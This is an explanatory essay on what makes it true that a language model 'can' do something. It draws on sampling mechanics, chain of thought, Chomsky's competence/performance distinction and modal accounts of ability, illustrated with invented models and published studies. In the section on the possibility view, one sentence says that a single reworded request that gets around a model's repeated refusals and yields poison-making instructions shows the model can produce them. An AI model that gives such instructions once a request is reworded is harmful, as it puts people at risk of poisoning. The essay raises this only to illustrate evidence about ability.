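# Competence, performance and dispositions: what it means to say that a language model has an ability

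## What is being asked when we say that a language model can do something

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People describe such programs mostly by what they can do, such as translate from Hindi, find a bug in software, or pass a bar examination. Developers list these abilities when they release a model, and regulators ask about the dangerous ones. Machine-learning researchers tend to write "capability" where philosophers write "ability", but they mean the same thing. It is less clear what would make it true that a model has an ability, because a model may fail at a task and then succeed when only the wording of the request changes, or when nothing changes at all.

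### How a model produces an answer

The program works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets the values of a very large collection of numbers, the weights, and in ordinary use those values then stay fixed. From the weights and whatever text comes in, the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the opening "So long and thanks for" as an example: "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A further procedure, the sampler, draws one token according to those odds and adds it to the text, and the computation starts again on the longer text. If the sampler draws "all", then "the" has a probability of 0.77 in the next round. The chance of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, about a third. The probability of a whole answer works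 the same way, as a product over its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A setting called the temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of token. At temperature τ, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the sampler squares them before rescaling, so if the four words above were the whole vocabulary, "all" would rise from 0.44 to 0.58 and "that" would fall from 0.08 to 0.02. In the limit of zero temperature, the sampler always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Once the weights, the input text and the sampler are fixed, every question has a definite success rate, which is the total probability of all the outputs that answer it correctly. A claim that a model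 "can" do something has to be about success rates like this or about something that underlies them.

The text given to the model, called the prompt, contains the user's request and usually a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the service adds before the request without showing the user. It may also contain worked examples. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, the prompt doesn't change the model's weights; it changes only the context from which the model computes.

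A language model's performance can depend heavily on whether the prompt asks it to write out intermediate steps before it answers, a practice called chain of thought. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports that early language models did badly on school word problems when they answered at once and much better when they first wrote down the steps. In the notation of *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), a model that answers at once draws an answer y from P(y|x), where x is the question. With chain of thought, it first draws some steps z from P(z|x), and then an answer from P(y|x,z). This helps because the network does a limited amount of computation for each token but can use what it has already written to compute the next one. For example, it can use a partial product from the second line when it writes the fifth.

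Multiplying long numbers shows the difference, since the school method consists of many small products and a sum. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), models as large as GPT-4 fail at multiplying two four-digit numbers even after training on that task. In the same paper, a model that learned with the steps written out, and then had them gradually removed, reaches perfect accuracy without writing any steps. Such a network can evidently multiply by writing out the steps, and it can in principle give the answer without them.

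In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with a second question. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Part of it uses requests paired with suitable responses. Another part is reinforcement learning, which *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes as guess and check. The model produces answers, a program scores them, usually for correctness, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training, unlike prompting, changes the model's weights.

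### The question, and some words for asking it

People readily say that a language model can write a sonnet, even when the model is stored on a disk and computing nothing. Linguistics and philosophy offer four main accounts of what makes it true that a model can do something when it is not doing it, or has never done it. On the first, an ability is a competence, which is some knowledge or computational capacity behind the behaviour. The second identifies an ability with success under at least one relevant set of conditions, and the third with the success that would follow if the system tried. The fourth treats it as a disposition.

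A disposition is a stable property that shows itself under certain conditions and exists even when it is not showing. A glass is fragile, for example, even if it sits untouched in a cupboard for a century and never breaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes dispositions of this sort from abilities, which belong only to agents and concern only actions. On that usage, speaking French is an ability but understanding French is not, because understanding a sentence is not typically an action. We would also have to settle whether a language model is an agent before asking whether it can multiply. Ordinary usage is broader. People say that a pocket calculator can take square roots, and "ability" applies to models in this wider sense.

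Someone can have an ability without having the opportunity to use it. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve. When she is at the service line with a racquet and ball, she also has the specific ability, which means she is in a position to serve now. A language model behind a service that cuts off every reply after three tokens may likewise have the general ability to write sonnets, but it lacks the specific ability because its replies are too short to contain one.

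Sometimes "can" means only that someone or something has the opportunity to act. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, takes this observation from the philosopher J. L. Austin and gives the example of a British citizen, who is able to apply for a passport even if they are bad at filling in forms. "This chatbot can search the web" is often a claim of this kind. It then means that the developer has connected a search tool, whether or not the chatbot finds anything useful with it.

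Kittle is concerned that people confuse two senses in which an ability can be general. Someone can have the ability without having an opportunity to use it, or the ability can cover a wide range of circumstances. He imagines four people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to music. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can use any music. In a silent room, all four still have the general ability in the first sense, because they lack only the opportunity to use it, but Margot's ability covers far more situations than Marvin's. A model that multiplies correctly under one exact wording of the prompt and fails under every paraphrase is like Marvin. It seems wrong to say that the model cannot multiply, and misleading to say that it can without mentioning that it needs that wording.

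Someone who rolls a six by luck was, in one sense, able to roll it, since they did. The philosopher Alfred Mele calls this a simple ability and contrasts it with an intentional ability, which requires some control over the result, such as a good player has over a serve. The simple sense is nearly useless for language models. A program that printed digits at random would occasionally print the correct product of two five-digit numbers, with a chance of one in ten billion based on Tsilivis and colleagues' estimate for a blind guess. People who ask whether a model can multiply don't mean ability in this sense. But it is hard to say what control amounts to in a system that may have no intentions. Even for humans, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, philosophers disagree about how much control an intentional ability needs. At least one, Matthew Mandelkern, has objected to the idea that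 "able" has such a sense at all.

### What counts as the model

The claim that a model can multiply also has a subject, and "the model" is a looser expression than it seems.

Some philosophers of machine learning define the model narrowly, as the weights together with the architecture, the design of the network that the weights fill in. They treat everything else as background conditions of a test, like the lighting in an eye examination. This includes the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, the sampler, the prompt, and any filters on what goes in or out. The convention fits what researchers do, since they vary prompts and samplers from one test to the next and still say they are testing the same model. It implies that a better prompt can never give a model a new ability, only bring out one it already had, and that any further training, however slight, produces a different model because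 it changes the weights.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes the opposite starting point and recommends that evaluators assess the deployed configuration, with its prompts, sampling settings, tools and surrounding workflow all specified. The paper supports this with two medical trials. In the first, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points above colleagues using conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above those colleagues. In a later trial using the same cases, the clinician and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI produced a synthesis. Clinicians' accuracy was between 82% and 85%, against 75% with conventional resources. This is good evidence that a hospital should test the whole arrangement, but it does not count against the tight boundary. Because GPT-4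 scored well on its own in the first trial, a defender of that boundary can say that the model had the ability throughout and the first workflow failed to use it.

In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) say that "model" may refer to the bare function that the weights define; to that function with its system prompt, sampling strategy and safety filters; to the same system in a running exchange with users; or to a full product with retrieval tools and fact-checkers. Each is a different system with different dispositions. No choice is right for every purpose, but evaluators have to state theirs so that readers know which system a score describes. The paper compares this to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile, but the glass and box together are not, so it is a mistake to test the pair and report the result as a fact about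 the glass. The authors recommend that every evaluation examine the system that users interact with. Safety work may need to look more closely at the system beneath the safeguards, since safeguards can fail under enough strain.

Whether a language model has an ability can depend on whether we count the sampler as part of the model. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) kept the weights fixed and changed only the sampler. An ordinary sampler picks one token at a time, so it can choose a promising start that has no good continuation. Suppose the possible two-token answers are ab, ba and bb, with relative weights of 40, 25 and 25. Greedy decoding begins with b, because the answers starting with b have a total weight of 50, and so it misses ab, the most likely answer. Karan and Du's method favours answers that are likely as wholes. It repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, rewrites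 everything after it, and keeps or drops the new version based on how probable each version is under the model. The method uses more computation but needs no training and no check on whether answers are correct. On competition mathematics, base models sampled this way did nearly as well as the same models after reinforcement learning, and on a programming test they did better. If the sampler is a background condition, the base models could already solve such problems in a single attempt, but if it is part of the model, Karan and Du built a more able model.

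Scaffolds, the software that developers wrap around a model to organise its work, make it harder to decide which abilities to credit to the model itself. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger AI systems wrote scaffolds for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the best scaffold raised its score from 0.489 to 0.912 without changing its weights. The paper interprets this as a reallocation of reasoning, in which the builder works out the structure of the task once and the small model handles what is left. A user of the combined system can fairly say that it does the task, but it would be hard to justify crediting the whole 0.912 to GPT-5.4-mini's weights.

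### Two invented models

A simple case helps to keep these choices apart. Models A and B are inventions, and so are their figures.

Model A gets multi-digit multiplications right in 2% of samples when the prompt asks for only the answer, and in 40% when the prompt asks it to write out the steps. Engineers then train model A with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, to produce model B. Model B gets 85% right when the prompt asks for only the answer, because it writes out the steps anyway.

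| Model | Request | What it writes | Correct samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | bare answer | the product alone | 2% |
| A | write out the steps | steps, then the product | 40% |
| B | bare answer | steps, then the product | 85% |

Real models can behave much like this. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to multiply two five-digit numbers. A set share of the training examples, a quarter in one case, showed the working, and the rest gave only the answer. Under greedy decoding, accuracy stayed near zero. At temperature 1 it jumped, in some runs, to roughly the share of examples with working, as one would expect if the model wrote out the working that often and was right whenever it did. Reinforcement learning then made the answers longer and raised greedy accuracy to as high as 100%. Before the reinforcement learning, whether these networks succeeded depended on how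 their output was sampled, whereas for model A it depends on the request.

"Multi-digit" also doesn't specify how long the numbers are. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested multiplication in DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed beyond twelve. A single success rate for "multiplication" would have depended mostly on which lengths the testers included. The percentages for A and B therefore assume one fixed set of problems.

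Whether model A can multiply depends partly on what "model A" refers to. If it refers to the weights, the first two rows of the table describe the same thing under two conditions, and someone has to decide which row counts and whether 40% is enough. A user who can draw many samples and check each one will care less about the success rate per sample than about the chance that at least one is right. Now suppose a company sells model A inside an app whose system prompt demands the product and nothing else. A customer who complains that the app cannot multiply is correct, since it succeeds only 2% of the time. An engineer who replies that the model can do much better is also correct, because the customer is describing the app and the engineer is describing the weights. The company could reach 40% by rewriting one line of the system prompt, or come close to 100% by connecting a calculator, though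 most people would then say that the calculator does the multiplying.

Under the tight convention, A and B are two models, so B's 85% is not in itself a fact about A. But a company that sells both under one name will say that its assistant has learned to multiply. The first and third rows use the same request, but the comparison isn't fair because A writes nothing down and B writes a great deal. No row gives B's success rate when it can't write out steps. If the training had only made A write out its steps every time, as well as it did before, B would have reached 40%, so the other 45 points must have come from something else.

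## Competence as the knowledge behind behaviour

An engineer who insists that model A can multiply, even though the app built on it gets only 2% of products right, is distinguishing what a system is able to do from what it does on a particular occasion. Linguists have made a similar distinction since the 1960s between competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, which is the use of that knowledge. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers later borrowed both terms, often without the theory behind them.

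### What a grammar allows and speakers cannot follow

The modern distinction between competence and performance comes from Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance is the use of language in real situations. Linguistic theory describes an ideal speaker-listener, who knows the language perfectly, lives among people who all speak alike, and never forgets the start of a sentence, loses attention or makes a slip. No real speaker is like this, and recordings of ordinary talk are full of false starts and changes of plan. Chomsky idealises the speaker because linguists have to work out the rules a speaker has mastered from behaviour that also reflects memory, distraction and error.

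This knowledge is mostly unconscious. Speakers usually can't state the rules, and what they do say about them may be wrong. A grammar, in Chomsky's sense, is a system of rules that assigns a structure to each of infinitely many sentences. It doesn't specify how a person produces or understands them.

On this view, "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is a correct English sentence. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025) uses it as its example of the gap between competence and performance. English lets a clause follow a noun to identify it, so "The mouse died" can become "The mouse that the cat bit died." Applying the same rule to "the cat" adds "that the dog chased" and gives the full sentence, which means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. The sentence is hard to follow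 because a reader has to remember "the mouse" and then "the cat" before reaching their verbs, and then match three verbs to three nouns in reverse order. "The dog chased the cat that bit the mouse that died" also uses the rule twice, but it is easy to read.

Linguists call the difficult pattern centre embedding. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant showed such sentences to native English speakers at two words a second, then gave them five seconds to answer a question about the innermost clause. The speakers answered only 32.3% of the questions correctly.

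Chomsky argues that no rule of English grammar could properly forbid a second embedding. Limiting how often a rule may apply would not capture the difficulty, because sentences can become just as hard when several different rules apply once each. A limit on memory explains the pattern better, since a device with a finite memory can handle clauses that pile up along one side of a sentence without end, but nested clauses eventually exceed its capacity. Ziv and colleagues add that the difficulty grows with each level of nesting and can vary with details such as a pronoun in the innermost clause ("that I chased" instead of "that the dog chased"). By contrast, people find a plain violation of grammar such as "John ate apple the" wrong rather than hard.

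So a person can fail to understand a sentence while having the rules that generate it. Chomsky also concludes that habits and dispositions to respond may be evidence about the mental reality behind speech, but they can't be what linguistics is about. This puts him at odds with the dispositional account of ability.

### Whether knowing a language is an ability

*Aspects* also says that knowing a language involves an implicit ability to understand indefinitely many sentences, which makes competence sound like an ability. Chomsky later rejected that reading in a passage of *Rules and Representations* (1980), quoted in *Grammars as objects of knowledge* (Tsohatzidis 2020). He describes someone who knows English and suffers a brain injury that leaves the language centres intact but prevents their use in speech, in understanding and even in thought. The effects then recede, and the person can speak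 English again without further exposure to it. Chomsky holds that the person knew English during the interval but had no capacity to use it, so knowledge can't be the same thing as ability.

The philosopher Anthony Kenny replied in *The Legacy of Wittgenstein* (1984). He agreed that the injured person still knew English, but thought one could also say that the person kept the capacity to speak it and temporarily couldn't exercise it. In the terms used above for the tennis player without a court, the person has lost the specific ability but kept the general one. Chomsky answered in 1988 that Kenny had invented a new sense of "ability" and given it all the properties of knowledge, so it was no surprise that the two coincided.

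Tsohatzidis uses the case of sleep to defend Kenny's distinction between having an ability and being able to exercise it. A conductor who is fast asleep can't conduct. If there were no distinction, she would lose her skill every night and get it back every morning without practice. This answers the charge that Kenny's distinction is made up. It also shows that the injury leaves open whether knowledge of a language is an ability, though it doesn't prove that it is one.

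Tsohatzidis also tries to use Chomsky's kind of argument against him. He imagines a child whose brain injury, a few weeks after birth, blocks every use of language, and who dies at ten with language centres as well developed as anyone else's. The child never knew English, he says, so knowledge of English can't consist in brain structure alone. This argument is less convincing, because a child who never understood a word had no chance to learn any, and that alone would explain why we judge that the child didn't know English. If the child's brain held everything that an English speaker's brain holds, including the vocabulary, it is much less clear that the child didn't know English.

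Chomsky was willing to give up the word "knowledge". According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, when philosophers doubted whether children could know a universal grammar, he told them to say "cognize" instead. He wanted the word to name a physical state that shows in behaviour but isn't defined by it.

The same dispute can arise over a language model. Suppose engineers scramble the model's last layer, so that it produces only noise, and restore the layer a week later. Both sides can say that something survived the week. For Chomsky, it is the undamaged structure, which explains why the model can write English again. Kenny would point to the fact that the model can do so without new training. An investigator following Chomsky would examine the inside of the network, while one following Kenny would test the model's behaviour after the layer is restored.

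### Three things "competence" could name in a network

Linguists often test grammatical knowledge with a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in a single feature which makes one of them ungrammatical. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the example "The keys to the cabinet", followed by either "are" or "is". The correct verb is "are", which agrees with "keys". The singular noun "cabinet" right before the verb can lead to the wrong choice, an error people also make.

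On the simplest reading, competence depends only on whether the model gives the grammatical verb a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. A model that gives "are" a probability of 0.08 at this point and "is" 0.02 passes this test. At temperature 1 it will still write "is" in one out of five cases where it writes either word, and on this reading those are errors of performance. Ziv and colleagues, who use the test themselves, call it extremely lenient because the slightest preference is enough to pass.

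The test also depends on how the sentences are paired. A sentence's probability depends on what people tend to talk about as well as on grammar, so an ungrammatical sentence about keys may well be more probable than a grammatical one about a lute in a volcano. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) derived predictions from this and tested them on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Within pairs, models tended to have stronger preferences where people did. Across unrelated sentences, probability separated the grammatical from the ungrammatical poorly. Probabilities therefore carry information about grammar, but no single threshold divides grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

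On a second reading, competence is an internal mechanism. A model could pass the keys test by making the verb agree with the first noun in the sentence, but it would then fail on "Near the cabinets the key is". To rule this out, researchers look at what produces the answer. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes how Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Fewer than a hundred components accounted for a large share of its behaviour on agreement. Early layers detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and where a distracting phrase begins. The network then moves the subject's number to the end of that phrase, where the last layers use it to raise the probability of matching verbs.

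Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, turn this reading into a measurement. They list the properties that ought to decide the answer and those that ought not to, and then overwrite the model's internal record of each one. Competence at a task T is the average agreement between what the model M predicts after such changes and what a correct causal account G of the task predicts:

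$$C_T(M\mid G)=\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,S\big(M(x\mid do(z)),\,G(x\mid do(z))\big)$$

Here x is the input, do(z) means forcing the properties to the values z, and S scores how similar the two predictions are, from 0 to 1. In the keys example, changing the recorded number of "keys" from plural to singular should switch the verb to "is", and changing the number of "cabinet" should do nothing. A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun would do the reverse and get a low score.

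Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, offer the third reading. They worry that defining competence as knowledge invites the objection that only people know things, so they define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For the keys sentence, the standard is choosing "are", and a model is competent if it has the capacity to do so under ideal conditions. On this reading, model A's 40% on multiplication when it writes out its steps is better evidence of its competence than its 2% when it doesn't.

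Chomsky could specify his ideal conditions because he knew roughly what interferes with a speaker's performance. For a network, someone still has to decide which conditions count as ideal. A prompt that explains subject-verb agreement and gives twenty examples might remove an obstacle, or it might teach the network the rule. The definition also implicitly settles the argument with Kenny. A capacity to succeed under good conditions is an ability, so competence in this third sense can't be the separate thing that Chomsky wanted to place behind the ability. Only the internal mechanism comes close to being that separate thing.

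The readings can classify the same model differently. A model that always makes the verb agree with the first noun prefers "are" but lacks the mechanism. Another model might have the right circuit and still prefer "is" because a competing circuit overrides it. Whether that second model is competent in Millière and Rathkopf's sense depends on whether ideal conditions include disabling the competing circuit.

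In a 2024 paper, Kyle Mahowald and colleagues divided competence differently, into formal and functional linguistic competence. Carchidi's *Creative Minds Like Ours?* (2024) explains that the formal kind is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities, and the functional kind is the ability to use language in real situations. Mahowald and colleagues argued that language models had largely acquired formal competence but lacked functional competence. They based the division on evidence that the human brain processes language separately from the rest of thought. *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (2024) used the same division and treated functional competence as an open question.

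The second half of that verdict was soon out of date. By 2026 Millière and Buckner could report that leading models matched or exceeded people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. The first half has also been disputed. Carchidi recounts a debate in which critics argued that models don't give stable judgements of grammaticality, and their opponents objected that people and models had been given different tasks. The terms are awkward too, because Mahowald and colleagues use "functional competence" to mean the use of language in real situations, which is nearly how Chomsky defined performance.

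### The case that language models have no competence

Ziv and colleagues give the strongest argument that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't apply to language models. One of them, the linguist Roni Katzir, had made it in 2023 against the psychologist Steven Piantadosi, who proposed treating language models as theories of human language. In people, a grammar explains which sentences are correct, and limits on memory and time explain why some correct sentences are hard. Ziv and colleagues see no such division in a language model. They see no reason to think more time or working memory would change what it does with centre-embedded sentences. If they are right, a model that fails on the mouse sentence has no intact knowledge behind its failure.

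Their other objection is that language models don't seem to separate correctness from likelihood. People recognise that the mouse sentence is correct but unlikely, and that "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is a likely mistake, whereas a language model appears to supply only a probability for the next token. They argue that asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical doesn't help, because its answer is one more likely continuation, and nobody has shown that the answer draws on an internal standard of correctness.

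Amouyal and colleagues' results count against the claim about time. They gave the same comprehension questions to 31 models and let some of them write out reasoning before answering. On doubly embedded sentences, writing out reasoning raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 25% to 86% and that of a small Qwen model by 33 points. GPT-5 scored 98% even at its low reasoning setting. A person who works out the mouse sentence on paper is doing something different from ordinary reading, but her success is still evidence that she knew the rules. A model's success can be evidence in the same way, even if writing out reasoning is a different process and not the same one with more memory.

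The results don't fit a pure memory account either. The smallest Qwen model lost 27 points on the same sentences when it reasoned, and the DeepSeek model that had gained so much on them got worse on all six other kinds of sentence in the study. One of those six also strains memory, so if reasoning simply relieved a memory limit, it should have helped there too. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested six models on sentences with up to six levels of embedding. Accuracy fell as the levels increased, which in people is a sign of a memory limit. But the models also did worse on sentences about implausible events than on those about plausible ones, and this gap grew, which suggests that they were guessing from what usually happens instead of parsing the sentence.

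The reply about likelihood relies on evidence from inside the network. Millière and Buckner cite work by Karim Lasri and colleagues, who erased information about grammatical number from a model's internal states and found that the model got worse at subject-verb agreement. Information that a subject is plural is not itself a probability, though it affects the probabilities the model assigns to words. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such research might eventually uncover a notion of correctness within language models. So far, researchers have found mechanisms for particular rules, such as agreement, and a model could have many of these without representing correctness in general.

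Millière is cautious about extending the human distinction to language models. A badly chosen sampler or an unfair test can make a model look worse than it is, but he doesn't think this amounts to a gap between competence and performance as Chomsky's followers understand them. He sees closer parallels where the model has a capacity but something inside it keeps that capacity from showing, as when a network misrepresents a grammatical feature that it can represent correctly elsewhere, or when several circuits compete to control the output.

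Millière reports a different objection from the philosopher Gabe Dupre. If human performance departs widely and systematically from human competence, then a model trained to imitate performance may reveal little about competence. Even a full account of how the model gets agreement right wouldn't show that people do it the same way. Dupre allows that a model could in principle learn human-like rules from such data, but he would find it surprising. Millière answers that the argument works only if the gap is large, which many linguists deny. Part of the case for a large gap was the claim that nobody could learn a language's structure from exposure alone, and language models have weakened that claim.

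Millière and Buckner's survey describes an experiment in which Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text where every verb stood next to its subject. The models still got agreement right when many words came between the two. The training text contained no examples of this, so imitation can't fully explain the result. Millière and Buckner conclude that categorical scepticism about learning syntax from data is hard to maintain. They grant that this doesn't explain how children acquire language, since the largest models are trained on far more text than any child hears. In any case, Dupre's argument is about what linguists can learn about people from models, and a model could have a competence of its own from which they would learn nothing.

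Carchidi's article in *Biolinguistics* reaches the Chomskyan conclusion from the way people use language. Ordinary speech isn't caused by the speaker's surroundings and has no limit on what it can express, yet it suits the occasion. Chomsky thinks science may never explain this, so he studies the mechanism that makes it possible. Carchidi argues that this is why we need to distinguish competence from performance. A chatbot produces a continuation whenever it gets a prompt and can't decide to keep quiet. Its answers suit the occasion because training has pushed them towards what users want. He concludes that language models aren't language users and that they offer no substitute for the distinction.

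This may be a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of human speech, but Chomsky's own example of an injured speaker undermines it as an argument that models lack competence. For a time the speaker makes no use of English, creative or otherwise, yet is supposed to have the competence throughout. If competence is the mechanism and not its use, then a lack of free, creative use can't show that the mechanism is missing.

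### When the method is not a human one

*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) dismisses such models as a guide to linguistic structure on the grounds that human language is a computational system that works in a fundamentally different way. One could easily go on to conclude that a model which gets its grammar right by other means has no real competence. Millière and Rathkopf call that inference mechanistic chauvinism.

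Their example is a network that learns a general procedure for adding numbers, different from the one people use. The network might add better than people do, and it would be strange to deny that it is competent just because its procedure is unfamiliar. A giant table of memorised sums would not count as competent, since it has no answer for a sum that isn't in it. On their view, competence depends on how general and flexible the procedure is.

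Millière and Rathkopf accept the human method as a starting point, but not as a requirement for competence. One might defend it as the proper standard, because people are the only undisputed case of thinking with language and models learn from what people have written. Millière and Rathkopf refuse to require it because a definition of competence that mentioned the workings of the brain would logically exclude every computer before anyone had run an experiment.

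The charge mostly doesn't apply to Ziv and colleagues or to Dupre, who ask whether language models can serve as evidence about human minds. For that purpose, a difference in method matters a great deal. The charge does apply to anyone who cites their conclusions as proof that a model can't handle English grammar. Carchidi reports a warning by Evelina Leivada and colleagues that human-level performance doesn't establish human-like competence. Millière and Rathkopf can agree with this, since they deny only that a competence has to be human-like to count as one.

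People also fall back on plausibility, and it fails them on unusual sentences, which is the critic's objection to it. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" literally means that one can ignore any head injury, but most readers take it to mean the opposite. In Amouyal and colleagues' study, people answered questions about such sentences correctly 28% of the time, against 83% for GPT-5. Nobody infers from such errors that English speakers don't understand negation. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of our own. Millière suspects something like it when critics excuse human errors as failures of performance but blame a model's errors on a lack of competence.

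Fairness doesn't require excusing every error, though. We can excuse people's errors when we have independent evidence that they know the rule they failed to apply, such as their success when they have more time, and the same standard should apply to models. DeepSeek-R1's multiplication was reliable up to six digits and almost never right beyond twelve. Those success rates alone fit two explanations. The model could have a general method but lose its place in long calculations, as a reader does in the mouse sentence, or it could have a patchwork of methods that doesn't cover numbers that long.

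## The possibility view: a model can do what it does under some conditions

Telling whether DeepSeek-R1 uses a general method or a patchwork would require examining its internals. Logicians and linguists have an account of "can" that doesn't depend on the method. On their account, something is able to do a thing if it does it in at least one possible situation of the relevant kind. If DeepSeek-R1 gets thirteen-digit products right under some other prompt, or with room to write more, then it is able to multiply numbers of that length.

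### Holding some facts fixed

The modern version of this account goes back to the philosopher David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer in the 1970s. For Lewis, saying that something can happen means that it is compatible with certain facts. An ape can't speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system rule it out. Lewis's larynx and nervous system allowed him to speak Finnish, so in that sense he could. But he had never learned the language, and given that fact as well, he couldn't speak it. Both statements are true because they are relative to different facts.

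Kratzer (1977), in *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean*, built this relativity into the meaning of the words. What must be so follows logically from some body of facts or rules, and what can be so is compatible with it. Philosophers usually put the idea in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been:

$$S \text{ can } \varphi \iff \text{in some world that meets condition } C,\ S \text{ does } \varphi$$

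Condition C specifies which facts about the actual world must stay the same. The sentence itself doesn't specify C, so C depends on the conversation in which the sentence is used.

Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, uses the sentence "Charley can play the piano" to show how the truth of an ability claim depends on C. If Charley is a trained pianist on an Arctic expedition, the sentence is true when we ignore his surroundings and false when we take them into account, as with the tennis player without a court. The same goes for a broken arm. The sentence can even be true of a Charley who has never had a lesson, if we are discussing which instruments his disability would let him learn. It seems unlikely that "can" has a separate meaning for each of these uses, and on this analysis it has one meaning and a condition that varies.

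Sometimes the conditions include obligations. A parent who says "I can't come to the party; I have to look after my children" means that going would conflict with an obligation, though they may be physically able to go. When a chatbot declines a request by saying "I can't help with that", the sentence is usually true in the same sense, because helping would break the developer's rules, but it is poor evidence about what the model's weights could produce.

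Schwarz holds that Charley's ability depends on his trained fingers and his memory in this world, not on what he does in other worlds. The other worlds are only a convenient way to describe what his fingers and memory enable him to do. Similarly, a model's weights explain why it would succeed with a prompt that nobody has tried.

Lewis's rule needs some repair before anyone applies it. Garrett (2026) points out in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"* that speaking Finnish doesn't logically contradict never having learned it, so logical compatibility is too weak a test. Garrett's speaking Finnish is also compatible with the fact that Trump is president, but it would be absurd to conclude that, relative to that fact, Garrett can speak Finnish. The first problem is easy to solve for language models, because the probability of every output follows by arithmetic if we hold fixed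 the network's weights and the rules by which it computes. The second is harder, because a thing can do more when we hold fewer facts fixed, and someone has to say which facts are enough.

### The version for language models

Some philosophers of machine learning have adapted Lewis and Kratzer's analysis to models by treating the prompt, the sampler and the tokenizer as background conditions. On their version, a model can do a task if there is some set of these conditions under which it reliably succeeds across the questions that test for the task. They added the requirement of reliable success across questions, since Lewis and Kratzer require only one situation in which the thing happens.

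The same philosophers suggest that machine-learning practitioners already work with this conception, and practice largely supports this. Researchers who get a poor score routinely try another prompt and treat the higher score as the better measure of the model. In 2023 Suvir Mirchandani and colleagues improved language models' results on a set of abstract puzzles by changing how the text was divided into tokens. It would be strange to say that the models learned to solve puzzles from the new division.

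The view's main attraction is that it explains why success and failure carry such different weight as evidence. A tester can show that a model is able to do something by finding one set of conditions that works, but has to rule out every set to show that it can't. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10<sup>250</sup> possible prompts of fifty tokens, and an evaluation might try a dozen. Sometimes the architecture rules out success: a network that accepts at most 4,000 tokens can't take in a whole novel at once. For most tasks there is no such argument, and "it cannot" means little more than "we haven't found a way to make it." Even if a model refuses a thousand requests for instructions on making a poison, a single reworded request that gets the instructions shows that the model can give them.

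An ability also doesn't have to persist when conditions change. Schwarz's example is the sprinter Usain Bolt, who in his prime could run 100 metres in under ten seconds, but not just after waking up, on an aeroplane, or without his running gear. It was enough that he could do it under a few rather special conditions. By the same standard, a model can do a task even if it needs one exact prompt, as Marvin needs his one song.

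### Kenny's objections and a random typist

Anthony Kenny, who disagreed with Chomsky about the injured speaker, also argued in the 1970s that ability is not a kind of possibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that ability would then have to obey the laws of modal logic, in which ◇ stands for "possibly", and he thought it broke two of them.

The first law is that whatever happens is possible:

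$$A \rightarrow \Diamond A$$

Kenny's counterexample to the modal analysis is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in her life and couldn't do it again. Suppose we hold fixed her arm, the board and the distance. On the modal analysis, she was able to hit the bull if she hits it in some possible situation where those facts hold. They hold in the actual situation, and she hits the bull there, so on this analysis she was able to.

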